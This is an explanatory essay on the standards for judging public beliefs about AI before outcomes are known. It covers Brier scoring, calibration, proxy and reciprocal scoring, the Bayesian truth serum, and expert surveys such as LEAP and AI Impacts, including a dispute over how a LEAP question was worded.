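# What public beliefs about AI should be scored against when experts and trend data disagree

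## What it takes to score a belief about AI

Public beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) are the views that people outside the field hold on what AI systems can do, how fast the systems will improve and how they will affect jobs, science and daily life. Pollsters have measured these views for years, and commentators regularly read the results as proof that the public overrates or underrates AI. Either verdict depends on a standard for comparison, such as an event that has since happened, expert opinion, a trend line or a market price. These standards disagree, sometimes badly, so the same person may look naive by one standard and well informed by another.

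The belief that AI is overhyped is too vague to mark right or wrong. For *Beyond the AI Hype*, the Centre for Future Generations reviewed the literature and interviewed colleagues and experts in the EU, and found no shared meaning for the term. Some people meant that start-up valuations had outpaced profits, or that infrastructure spending had outpaced revenue. Others were talking about when new capabilities would arrive, or the risks and benefits they would bring.

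These readings can contradict each other. The newsletter Understanding AI described several sceptics in 2025. Ed Zitron, a writer, expects OpenAI never to make a profit and to collapse within a few years. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the industry over-predicts and that useful AI agents will take a decade, yet he doubts that companies are building too many data centres. Both men could say "AI is overhyped", and on investment they disagree. (Most Americans think companies invest too much in AI, according to YouGov (2026), which puts them nearer to Zitron.)

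Whether AI is overhyped also depends on whose predictions it is judged against. In December 2024 Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) quotes him beside much more modest forecasts. LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a repeated survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions. The experts' median forecast (the middle answer when answers are ranked) was that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Someone can consistently think that Musk overhyped AI and that the panel underrated it.

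Including a number doesn't automatically make a belief easier to score. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, cited an MIT study in which 95% of companies that ran AI pilots found little or no return. Understanding AI checked the study and found that the 95% referred to custom-built business tools, while pilots based on general-purpose models such as ChatGPT succeeded 40% of the time. It is still true that most pilots fail, but "nearly all pilots fail" is true only of the custom tools.

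Forecasters write resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true. Good criteria specify the quantity, the deadline and the source that will settle any dispute. "Investment in AI will soar" specifies none of these. In one LEAP question, by contrast, forecasters predict the figure that Our World in Data, a statistics site, will report for global private AI investment by 2030, against a baseline of $130 billion for 2024. Someone who thinks driverless cars are overhyped could likewise estimate the probability that they will make fewer than 20% of US rideshare trips at the end of 2030. The median expert forecast is 20%.

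### Scoring a probability

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Yudkowsky writes in *Well-calibrated probabilities* that when a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The statistician A. P. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), defines calibration for a very long run of weather forecasts. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster used.

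The usual overall measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. In its common form, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The five forecasts here are invented.

| Claim, to be settled by 31 December | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
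|---|---|---|---|
| A named company releases a new flagship model | 90% | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| A named parliament passes a law on AI liability | 20% | No (0) | 0.04 |
| Over half of adults in a named survey use AI weekly | 70% | Yes (1) | 0.09 |
| The top score on a named test passes 80% | 60% | No (0) | 0.36 |
| National unemployment exceeds a stated level | 10% | No (0) | 0.01 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.102** |

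Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Someone who leaned the same way as this forecaster on every question, but with total certainty, would have scored 0.20, because the one miss adds a full point before averaging. Forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could game earlier scoring systems by announcing something other than what they believed. Brier (1950) designed this score, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, to remove that incentive.

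Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and announces a probability *p*. The expected penalty is 0.7 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.3 × *p*², which is 0.21 at *p* = 0.7, 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.30 at *p* = 1. It is lowest at 0.7, the probability the forecaster actually believes. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

A low Brier score takes more than calibration, though. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) restates the classic result that the score is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. Calibration measures how far each stated probability is from the share of events given that probability that happened. Refinement measures how well the forecaster sorted the events that happened from those that did not. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. One who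 says 0% or 100% and is always right also has perfect calibration, but scores zero. The paper also recalls a 1998 theorem that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the outcomes. So if the public were calibrated about AI, people's confidence would be about right, but they could still know very little.

### How many outcomes it takes

A person who gives an event a 70% chance may be perfectly calibrated even if it doesn't happen, since 30% of such events should fail to happen. The table can't show calibration either, because each probability appears in it only once. The share of events that came true at each level is therefore either 0% or 100%, which is no test of a 70% forecast. Five forecasts at 70% would still be too few, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer of them come true about 47% of the time. Telling a true rate of 70% from one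 of 60% with reasonable confidence takes more than 80 independent outcomes.

Large errors show up after fewer forecasts. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained only half the time when forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more.

Independence is especially hard to achieve with questions about AI. One jump in AI capabilities may raise test scores, investment and workplace use in the same year, so that twenty questions provide only about as much evidence as three or four. Economists call such a common cause an aggregate shock. *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski, 1989) describes the extreme case, in which a single event determines everyone's outcome and the observed frequency can only be zero or one. Most polls about AI are like this. If ten thousand people say whether they think AI will raise unemployment by 2030, all their answers will be scored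 against the same outcome.

### Poll shares are not probabilities

Most polls don't ask for a probability. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference over the next 20 years, and 71% chose fewer. That figure shows how many people chose the answer, but not how sure they were.

Suppose that 30% of respondents agree with the statement "AI will do most office work by 2035". Manski worked out what a researcher can infer from such a poll, on the generous assumption that people say yes exactly when they think the event more likely than not. Even then, the share who say yes isn't the probability the public assigns to the event, since the share would rise from 0% to 100% if everyone's probability moved from 49% to 51%. People who say yes have probabilities between 50% and 100%, and those who say no have probabilities between 0% and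 50%. With 30% saying yes, the average probability is at least 0.3 × 50% = 15% and at most 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 50% = 65%, so the public could think the claim far-fetched or probable.

Manski applied these limits to survey data about young Americans' own plans. In autumn 1973, 43% of the men surveyed said they expected to be taking academic courses a year later, and 33% were. That result is compatible with accurate beliefs, as any result from 22% to 72% would have been. But 17% expected to take vocational courses and 5% did, which is below the lower limit of 9%. So yes-or-no answers can sometimes be used to detect an error, provided that it is large and there are many separate outcomes to check.

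Verbal scales are no better, because "very likely" and "fairly likely" mean different things to different people, as Manski (2004) notes in *Measuring Expectations*, and a respondent may use them inconsistently from one question to the next. Surveys can fix this by asking for a percentage. Manski reports that respondents answer such questions as readily as verbal ones and use the whole scale, usually rounding to the nearest 5%, although survey researchers long doubted that ordinary people could give percentages.

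Professionals make this mistake too. *Introducing LEAP* first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. A reader objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability, and the institute corrected the wording. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will take 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The two numbers can differ even for a careful respondent. Someone who puts the chance of rapid progress at 20%, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it does not, should predict a share of 26%.

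### Three kinds of claim

Beliefs about AI differ in what could ever settle them, and it helps to sort them by that before choosing a standard.

Claims about what AI can do now, or how much people use it, can be checked against facts. Driverless cars made 0.27% of US rideshare trips in the last quarter of 2024, so anyone who believed the figure was 10% was wrong, whatever the experts thought. Claims about ability need more care, because the result depends on which system is tested, on which tasks, and how often it has to succeed. The Centre for Future Generations argues for looking at the peaks of AI performance, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, rather than at its famous blunders, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". That seems right for judging what the technology might change, but it is the wrong test of whether an office worker can trust a chatbot's arithmetic, and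 beliefs about that kind of reliability shouldn't be scored against peak performance.

Claims about a near date can eventually be checked against the facts if their criteria are clear. LEAP's median expert expects driverless cars to make 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expects 12%. In early 2031, we will be able to see which forecast was closer. Until then, a critic who says the public's forecast is too low is scoring it against a stand-in, a standard used in place of the unknown outcome. A biased stand-in can make accurate forecasts look wrong.

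The third group holds claims that lie decades away or are worded too vaguely to check. Waiting can settle a distant claim, but it doesn't help with a vague one. A distant claim with clear criteria may even resolve early. LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famously hard problems in mathematics. Such a question can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the deadline, so early tallies tend to favour people who expected a lot from AI.

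The claim that AI will "transform society" will probably be harder to score. Definitions of transformative AI range from the reorganisation of some industries to a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, as the Centre for Future Generations found. In LEAP's survey, experts gave an average probability of 63% that AI will by 2040 have at least the impact of a "technology of the century", like electricity, while the public gave 43%. No instrument measures that impact, so someone will have to judge it. Even Pew's question about jobs is hard to score because it is about what AI will *lead to*. In 2046 people will be able to count the jobs that exist but not the jobs that would have existed without AI. Beliefs of this sort need to be scored against a substitute for the actual outcome now, and may always need to be.

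### The candidates

Beliefs about AI could be scored against five sources. Expert opinion is the pooled judgement of people who study or build AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares it with the answers of superforecasters and the public. Forecasting records make it possible to give more weight to people whose earlier predictions came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* provides one such record, with 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 and 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Benchmark trends extrapolate AI systems' past scores on fixed sets of tasks. Market prices show what people will pay for a contract on an event, or for shares in companies that would gain from it. Economic data record what firms and workers have done with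 AI so far, in spending, output and employment.

When the outcome is known, it takes precedence over all five stand-ins. But most of what people argue about in AI is still unresolved, and a layperson who wants to hold the right degree of confidence on those questions has only the stand-ins to go by. If the stand-ins disagree, is there still anything to calibrate to?

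## Scoring beliefs before the outcome is known

The Brier score compares a probability with the outcome. Before the outcome is known, a critic can score the probability against a substitute, such as the experts' median forecast. Some substitutes produce much the same ranking of people's beliefs as the outcome would, while others reverse it.

### Noise and bias

Suppose an event has a true chance *t*, and someone believes the chance is *p*. (For a one-off event, *t* is the probability a forecaster would reach by making the best possible use of everything knowable today.) The penalty will be (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so the expected Brier score is *t*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *t*)*p*². Multiplying this out and rearranging gives:

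(*p* − *t*)² + *t*(1 − *t*)

Only the first term depends on the belief. The second term reflects luck and is the same for everyone. For an event with a 50% chance, it is 0.25, even for someone who knows the true chance. So on average, the person whose belief is closer to *t* gets the better score.

A belief *p* can also be scored against a stand-in *q* instead of the outcome. If *q* is noisy but equals the true chance *t* on average, the expected penalty is (*p* − *t*)² plus the variance of *q*. That variance doesn't depend on *p*, so the expected ranking of beliefs stays the same. The outcome is also a noisy measure of *t*. When the true chance is 50%, the outcome is still either 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.25, while an unbiased expert forecast that typically misses by ten points has a variance of about 0.01. Over a handful of questions, such a forecast could therefore identify the better-informed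 person more reliably than the outcomes would.

Bias does more damage. If *q* is off by *b* on average, the expected penalty becomes (*p* − *t* − *b*)² plus the variance, which is lowest at *p* = *t* + *b*. Someone who shares the bias therefore gets the best expected score, while the expected penalty for someone who believes the truth is *b*² higher.

Imagine an event with a true chance of 50%. Experts put it at 10% and the public at 20%.

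| Belief | Expected Brier score, using the outcome | Penalty, using the experts' 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (experts) | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 20% (public) | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| 50% (the true chance) | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The ranking is reversed. A critic who relied on the expert figure would also report that people overestimate the chance by a factor of two, when they underestimate it by 30 points.

A heavily biased standard can still rank two beliefs correctly, because the ranking depends only on which side of their midpoint the standard falls. The public's 20% and a rival's 10% have a midpoint of 15%. If the true chance is 50%, an expert figure of 16% is 34 points too low but still correctly ranks the public above the rival. If the true chance is 16%, an expert figure of 14% is only two points too low but wrongly ranks the rival first. Small biases matter most when the beliefs being compared are close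 together.

Asking more questions reduces the effect of noise, but not necessarily of bias. On each question, a bias of *b* shifts the gap between two people's penalties by 2*b* times the difference between their beliefs. If the experts overestimate as often as they underestimate, these shifts tend to cancel out. But if they consistently underestimate AI, the person with lower expectations gains a small advantage on each question, and adding questions makes the wrong verdict look more reliable.

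### Proxies built from a crowd

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) turns this reasoning into a way to score forecasters immediately. One of its examples is whether humans will have travelled to Mars by 2030. Few forecasters would wait years to be paid for answering that question. Under a proxy scoring rule, forecasters state a probability and earn more the closer it is to a proxy, which is the researchers' own estimate of the true chance. For the squared-error version, the paper proves that honest reporting is the single best strategy if and only if the proxy is right on average.

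The crowd's average forecast, the obvious proxy, tends to be too close to 50%. The paper's example is a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with each bias equally likely. Two people each flip it once in private and see heads. Each should then give a 68% chance of heads on the next flip, so their average is 68%. Anyone who knew about both flips would say 76%, because two heads are stronger evidence than one.

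To correct for this, the researchers pushed the average away from 50%. They replaced an average of *m* with *m*² / (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²), which turns 70% into 84%. How far to push depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If both people had watched the same flip, 68% would have been correct and any push would have added error. The researchers took the exponent of 2 from earlier seasons of the same forecasting tournament, where the outcomes were already known. Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) have no such history. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

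Witkowski and colleagues tested their proxy on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied geopolitical forecasts to the US intelligence community. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered many of the same questions and compared how often proxy scores and scores based on real outcomes identified the better forecaster. With 30 questions, they estimate that the proxy was right 73% of the time and real outcomes 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than real outcomes, as its lower variance would suggest. With more questions, it improved more slowly than real outcomes did and seemed to level off at a lower accuracy, which the researchers took as a sign of some remaining bias.

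That is a respectable result for short-run political questions. It is less reassuring for questions about AI in 2040, because nobody knows how far to push the average toward 0% or 100%, or even whether it is on the right side of 50%.

Another approach is to estimate the proxy's errors and correct for them. Surrogate scoring rules, described in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), do this by building a noisy guess at each outcome from everyone's predictions, estimating how often such guesses are wrong, and adjusting the scores accordingly. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), scores computed this way came close to people's true Brier scores in a competition with more than 1,000 participants and over 100 geopolitical events. But the error rates have to be estimated from the predictions themselves, so if nearly everyone leans the same way for the same reason, their agreement will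 look like accuracy.

### Predicting other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The closest predictions earn the most, so organisers can pay people promptly for their views on how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century.

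The paper uses a model to explain why rewarding forecasters for matching another group needn't lead them to guess what is fashionable. Each forecaster gathers evidence that is noisy but right on average, and knows that the others are doing the same. With nothing else to go on, a forecaster's best estimate of the truth is also the best estimate of what the others will say, so reporting it honestly maximises the prize. But the assumption that evidence is right on average excludes the problem in the table above. If everyone's evidence leans in the same direction, everyone can report honestly, match the other group and win the prize for a wrong answer.

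Another risk is that forecasters could match perfectly without doing any work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie could all simply forecast zero pandemic deaths. Preventing this requires at least one forecaster who always makes a serious effort. The others must know that such a person is taking part and expect serious effort to lead everyone to the same answer. Forecasters also have reason to ignore evidence that they think the other group has missed. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

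In June 2021, Karger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment that asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about the end of that month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group could win prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes, another for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group by random draw. The first two groups were about equally accurate, with median scores of −0.53 and −0.52 on a scale where lower is better, against −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group scored against superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored against real outcomes.

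So people will work as hard to match a good panel as to match reality. But the experiment couldn't show what happens when the panel is wrong, because its panel was good. The superforecasters' median score was −0.87.

The paper's other study comes closer to that. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 different policies or bundles. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies by lives saved in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2020, with no new policy, was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. They forecast about 110,000 deaths for 2021, and that year's total had passed 300,000 by the end of September. One pandemic is too little evidence to call these forecasters badly calibrated, and the 2020 figure was close to their 75th percentile,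 which actual outcomes should exceed a quarter of the time. But the teams' agreement on the policies did not prevent them from sharing a large error on total deaths.

Reciprocal scoring of the public would measure how well people know what experts think. A layperson who correctly believed that the experts' estimate was far too low would score higher by repeating it than by giving their own. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends such methods as a supplement to scoring against real outcomes, which seems the right way to use them.

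### Surprisingly common answers

Dražen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at MIT, introduced the Bayesian truth serum in *Science* in 2004 for questions that have no checkable answer, such as those about opinions and tastes. Respondents choose an answer and also estimate the share of other people who will choose each option. They earn points for an accurate estimate, and more points if their own answer is more common than the group predicted.

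Suppose 30% of respondents say they trust chatbots with medical questions, and everyone had predicted 20%. Those who said yes score the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.41 points, and those who said no score the natural logarithm of 70/80, or about −0.13.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who trusts chatbots will usually give a higher estimate of how many people trust them than someone who doesn't. The trusting person therefore expects the group as a whole to underestimate trust, and sees "yes" as the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. Prelec proved that in a large group, each person does best by answering honestly if the others do too. The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations about the population and adjusts them based only on their own opinion. The organiser doesn't need to know what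 those expectations are.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which the researchers had made up. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented items, and paying participants by their scores made them more truthful.

An honest opinion can still be mistaken. A later version of the method, which the economist Robin Hanson explains in *Surprising Popularity*, treats the answer that gets more votes than the group predicted as the one most likely to be true. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes and assume that most others will agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect the majority to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method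 picks it even if it loses the vote.

The "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, works because a minority knows the answer and knows that others don't. With forecasts about AI in 2030, nobody knows the answer yet. An answer might be surprisingly popular because better-informed people favour it or because outsiders have underestimated its enthusiastic following, and the votes alone don't show which.

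### Letting a future panel decide

A researcher can have a later panel settle the question instead of asking today's experts. That should be a large improvement, because the judges will have seen what happened. LEAP does this for outcomes that no statistic captures. It gives detailed scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cancer treatments. At the end of 2030, a panel is due to choose the scenario that fits best, and respondents in 2025 had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one.

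*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported these answers on 10 November 2025 as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, the reader who objected, soon criticised the scenarios in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, and added on 20 November that the answers didn't appear to be probabilities. Bouchard compared the survey question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. The sensible answers are about 0% and about 100%, and a person who thinks an eruption 51% likely might well answer 100%.

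The volcano example also shows when the method can work. If the panel will be unanimous and correct, the *average* share a respondent should expect equals the probability of an eruption, here 51%. That average is the best answer to give because the institute scores answers by squared error. But respondents have to work this out, and most people wouldn't naturally write down the average.

A panel adds a further distortion if its members might disagree or make mistakes. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal separates three questions that the LEAP report conflated: how likely rapid progress is, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid" as its most common answer, and what share of the panel will choose it. The survey asked the third question, but the report's main text presented the results as answers to the first, and a footnote described the second.

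If the panel leans towards "rapid", an expert should expect the share of panelists who choose it to be well above the expert's own probability of rapid progress. For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. If answers are scored by squared error, the expert should answer with the expected share, which is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If they are scored by absolute error, the expert should answer 20%, because there is a 77% chance that the share will be exactly 20%.

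The same calculation can convert the experts' average answer of 23% into the chance they gave rapid progress. If every expert had answered the question as written and expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, that chance would be 23% on average. If they expected the 90% and 20% in the example, it would be about 4%. If they expected 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 5% otherwise, it would be about 33%. The survey had no question about what they expected of the panel, so the 23% is consistent with all of these beliefs.

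Disagreement of this kind is likely. In the forum discussion, one of the report's authors said some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025. Bouchard gave it less than a 0.1% chance of coming true by the end of 2030. If informed people disagree this much about the present, a panel could also disagree about 2030 after living through it.

By 2 December the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Titotal welcomed the change but argued that it couldn't fix the data. The scenarios and question ran to three and a half pages, and if the institute itself had mixed up the three versions, many respondents probably had too. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so. The published average may therefore combine forecasts of how panelists will vote with direct estimates of the scenario's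 probability.

The researchers chose this design because they wanted a question that they could eventually score, and because they trust the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, also replied that each of its five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, which is a fair point about the report as a whole. One of the researchers cited proxy scoring and reciprocal scoring as precedents, but proxy scoring asks people for a probability and compares it with a proxy, whereas LEAP asked people to forecast the proxy. Titotal would ask for the probability directly, and then ask what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid. That seems better to me than the original design, because the first answer records the belief and the second can help show how much the respondent trusts the judges.

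### What a stand-in must satisfy

The algebra assumes that the stand-in measures the same thing as the belief, and the LEAP episode shows that a critic of public opinion has to make sure it does. A predicted vote share can't correct someone's probability, and a forecast of what AI will be able to do can't correct a belief about how many people will use it.

The stand-in must also be independent of the people it ranks. If it is the experts' own median, the experts as a group get a perfect score however wrong they are, and the public can at best tie. Shared sources cause a milder version of this problem, because people who read the same newsletters as the experts will share some of their mistakes and score better for it.

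Above all, a stand-in for the unknown outcome must be right on average for the kind of question being scored, or wrong by an amount that the critic can estimate and subtract. Noise is tolerable if there are enough separate questions. Bias is harder to rule out, because even an honest, hard-working and unanimous panel can be biased. The critic can check for it by comparing the panel's earlier forecasts with what happened, using questions similar enough that the same bias would probably carry over.

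## Expert opinion as the standard

Expert opinion is an obvious substitute for an outcome that isn't yet known. If a layperson disagrees with nearly every cardiologist about a heart drug, the layperson is probably wrong, and we can say so before the trial results are in. Scoring public beliefs about AI against expert forecasts would work the same way, and it has a well-known precedent in economics.

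### Caplan's economists

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan used a 1996 survey that put the same questions about the US economy to about 1,500 members of the public and 250 economists with doctorates. The two groups gave very different answers. The public was much more likely, for example, to blame the economy's troubles on foreign aid, immigration and corporate downsizing.

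A gap between economists and the public doesn't show which side is wrong. Economists tend to have high incomes and secure jobs, so they might believe what suits people like them. Caplan tested this with regressions that compared economists with laypeople of similar income, job security and politics. If self-interest or ideology had produced the gap, it should have mostly disappeared in this comparison. Most of it remained, and Caplan attributed the rest to public error. He also estimated what the public would think if people kept their incomes and politics but gained an economist's training, and called the result the views of an "enlightened public". He argued that anyone who still sided with the public had to explain how the experts had gone wrong.

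Only part of this carries over to AI. The regressions depend on having laypeople whose interests resemble the experts', so that training is the main remaining difference. In AI, knowledge and interest are hard to separate, because people at the leading companies often own shares in them and also see new models before anyone else. Caplan's argument also depends on experts broadly agreeing. Many of his questions were about how the economy works, on which economists had decades of data, while questions about AI in 2040 concern systems that nobody has built.

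### Who answers the surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In 2023, it invited around 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading conferences and journals. According to its *FAQ*, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk, and respondents received $50. About 15% (2,778 people) took part.

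The next round, fielded in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. The headline of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey, which appeared in November 2026, favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That result is about what researchers want, so a member of the public who wants something else hasn't made a forecasting error.

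LEAP recruits fewer people but requires more work from each. Murphy and colleagues sought the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. They listed highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and accepted recommendations from invitees. The first three waves had 339 experts, of whom 119 worked on policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Experts can earn $2,000 a year for completing the monthly surveys, plus prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

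The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had been especially engaged participants in the institute's earlier studies. They earn $8 a survey and spend a median of 29 minutes on it. Murphy and colleagues checked whether the public's lower forecasts might reflect less effort by comparing people who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more progress from AI.

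### What LEAP's experts expect

In the eighth wave of its survey, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI will be by 2040. Respondents assigned probabilities to the levels of a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Their combined probability for level 8 or higher was 70%, up from 63% in the summer of 2025. Superforecasters' answers were nearly identical.

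The public expected less. Among people who answered in both waves, the public's average level rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. (The public also gave a later date than the experts for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks.)

The same wave asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

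"Experts expect AGI in 2050" is therefore a slightly misleading summary. Someone who held exactly these views would give AGI a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance by 2050, and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. They would also give it a 20% chance by 2039, so AGI in the 2030s wouldn't prove the forecast wrong.

### Is a median a standard?

The median member of the public in LEAP predicted that generative AI will assist 10% of US work hours in 2030, while the median expert predicted 18%. But a quarter of the experts predicted 9% or less and another quarter predicted 30% or more, so the public median is within the middle half of expert opinion.

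Murphy and colleagues measured this spread by pooling all the experts' forecasts into one distribution and splitting its variance into disagreement between experts and each expert's uncertainty about their own forecast. Across the questions that allowed this split, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance and individual uncertainty for 49%. For work hours in 2030, the pooled forecasts had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, and individual uncertainty accounted for 53% of the variance. That works out to standard deviations of about 16 points for individual uncertainty and 15 points for disagreement, so the public's eight-point "error" is about half the size of the typical disagreement between experts.

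As a group, experts still expect faster AI progress than the public does. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that where the two groups disagreed, the public expected less progress than experts more than three times as often as it expected more. But the groups' views overlap substantially. On questions about AI's progress and impact, a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

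The experts' median can still serve as a standard when they disagree widely. With about 300 experts, individual errors partly cancel out, and sampling error would probably move the median on work hours by only a point or two. The median still includes the errors that the experts share.

Shared errors can even come from the questionnaire. LEAP told respondents that AI assisted 2% of work hours, a figure from an early version of a research paper whose later version implied about 4.1%. Experts who made their forecasts by multiplying the 2% figure would have forecast too low, making their median too low as well.

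The choice of panel can also determine whether the public is judged to overrate or underrate a technology. The public expects driverless cars to make 12% of US rideshare trips at the end of 2030, which is lower than the experts' forecast of 20% but higher than the median superforecaster's 8%.

Medians are least informative when opinion splits into camps. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed AI Impacts' 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found this split in answers about when machines will be able to do every job. For 2080 and 2100, many researchers gave probabilities near zero and many others near 100%. If 51 researchers out of 100 say 0% and 49 say 100%, the median is 0%. If two of the 51 switch to 100%, the median jumps to 100%.

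The expert median also changes over time. In 2022, AI Impacts' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2047. A layperson who answered 2047 both times would have been scored as 13 years too early in 2022 and exactly right in 2023, even if they had learned nothing in between.

### Two questions, seventy years apart

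The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest as a forecast, but it still shows most clearly how much an expert median can depend on wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about the same achievement in two ways. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labor", reached when machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. For both questions, the researchers told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

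The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do every occupation by 2116. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for occupations was more than sixty years after the date for tasks. But an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier.

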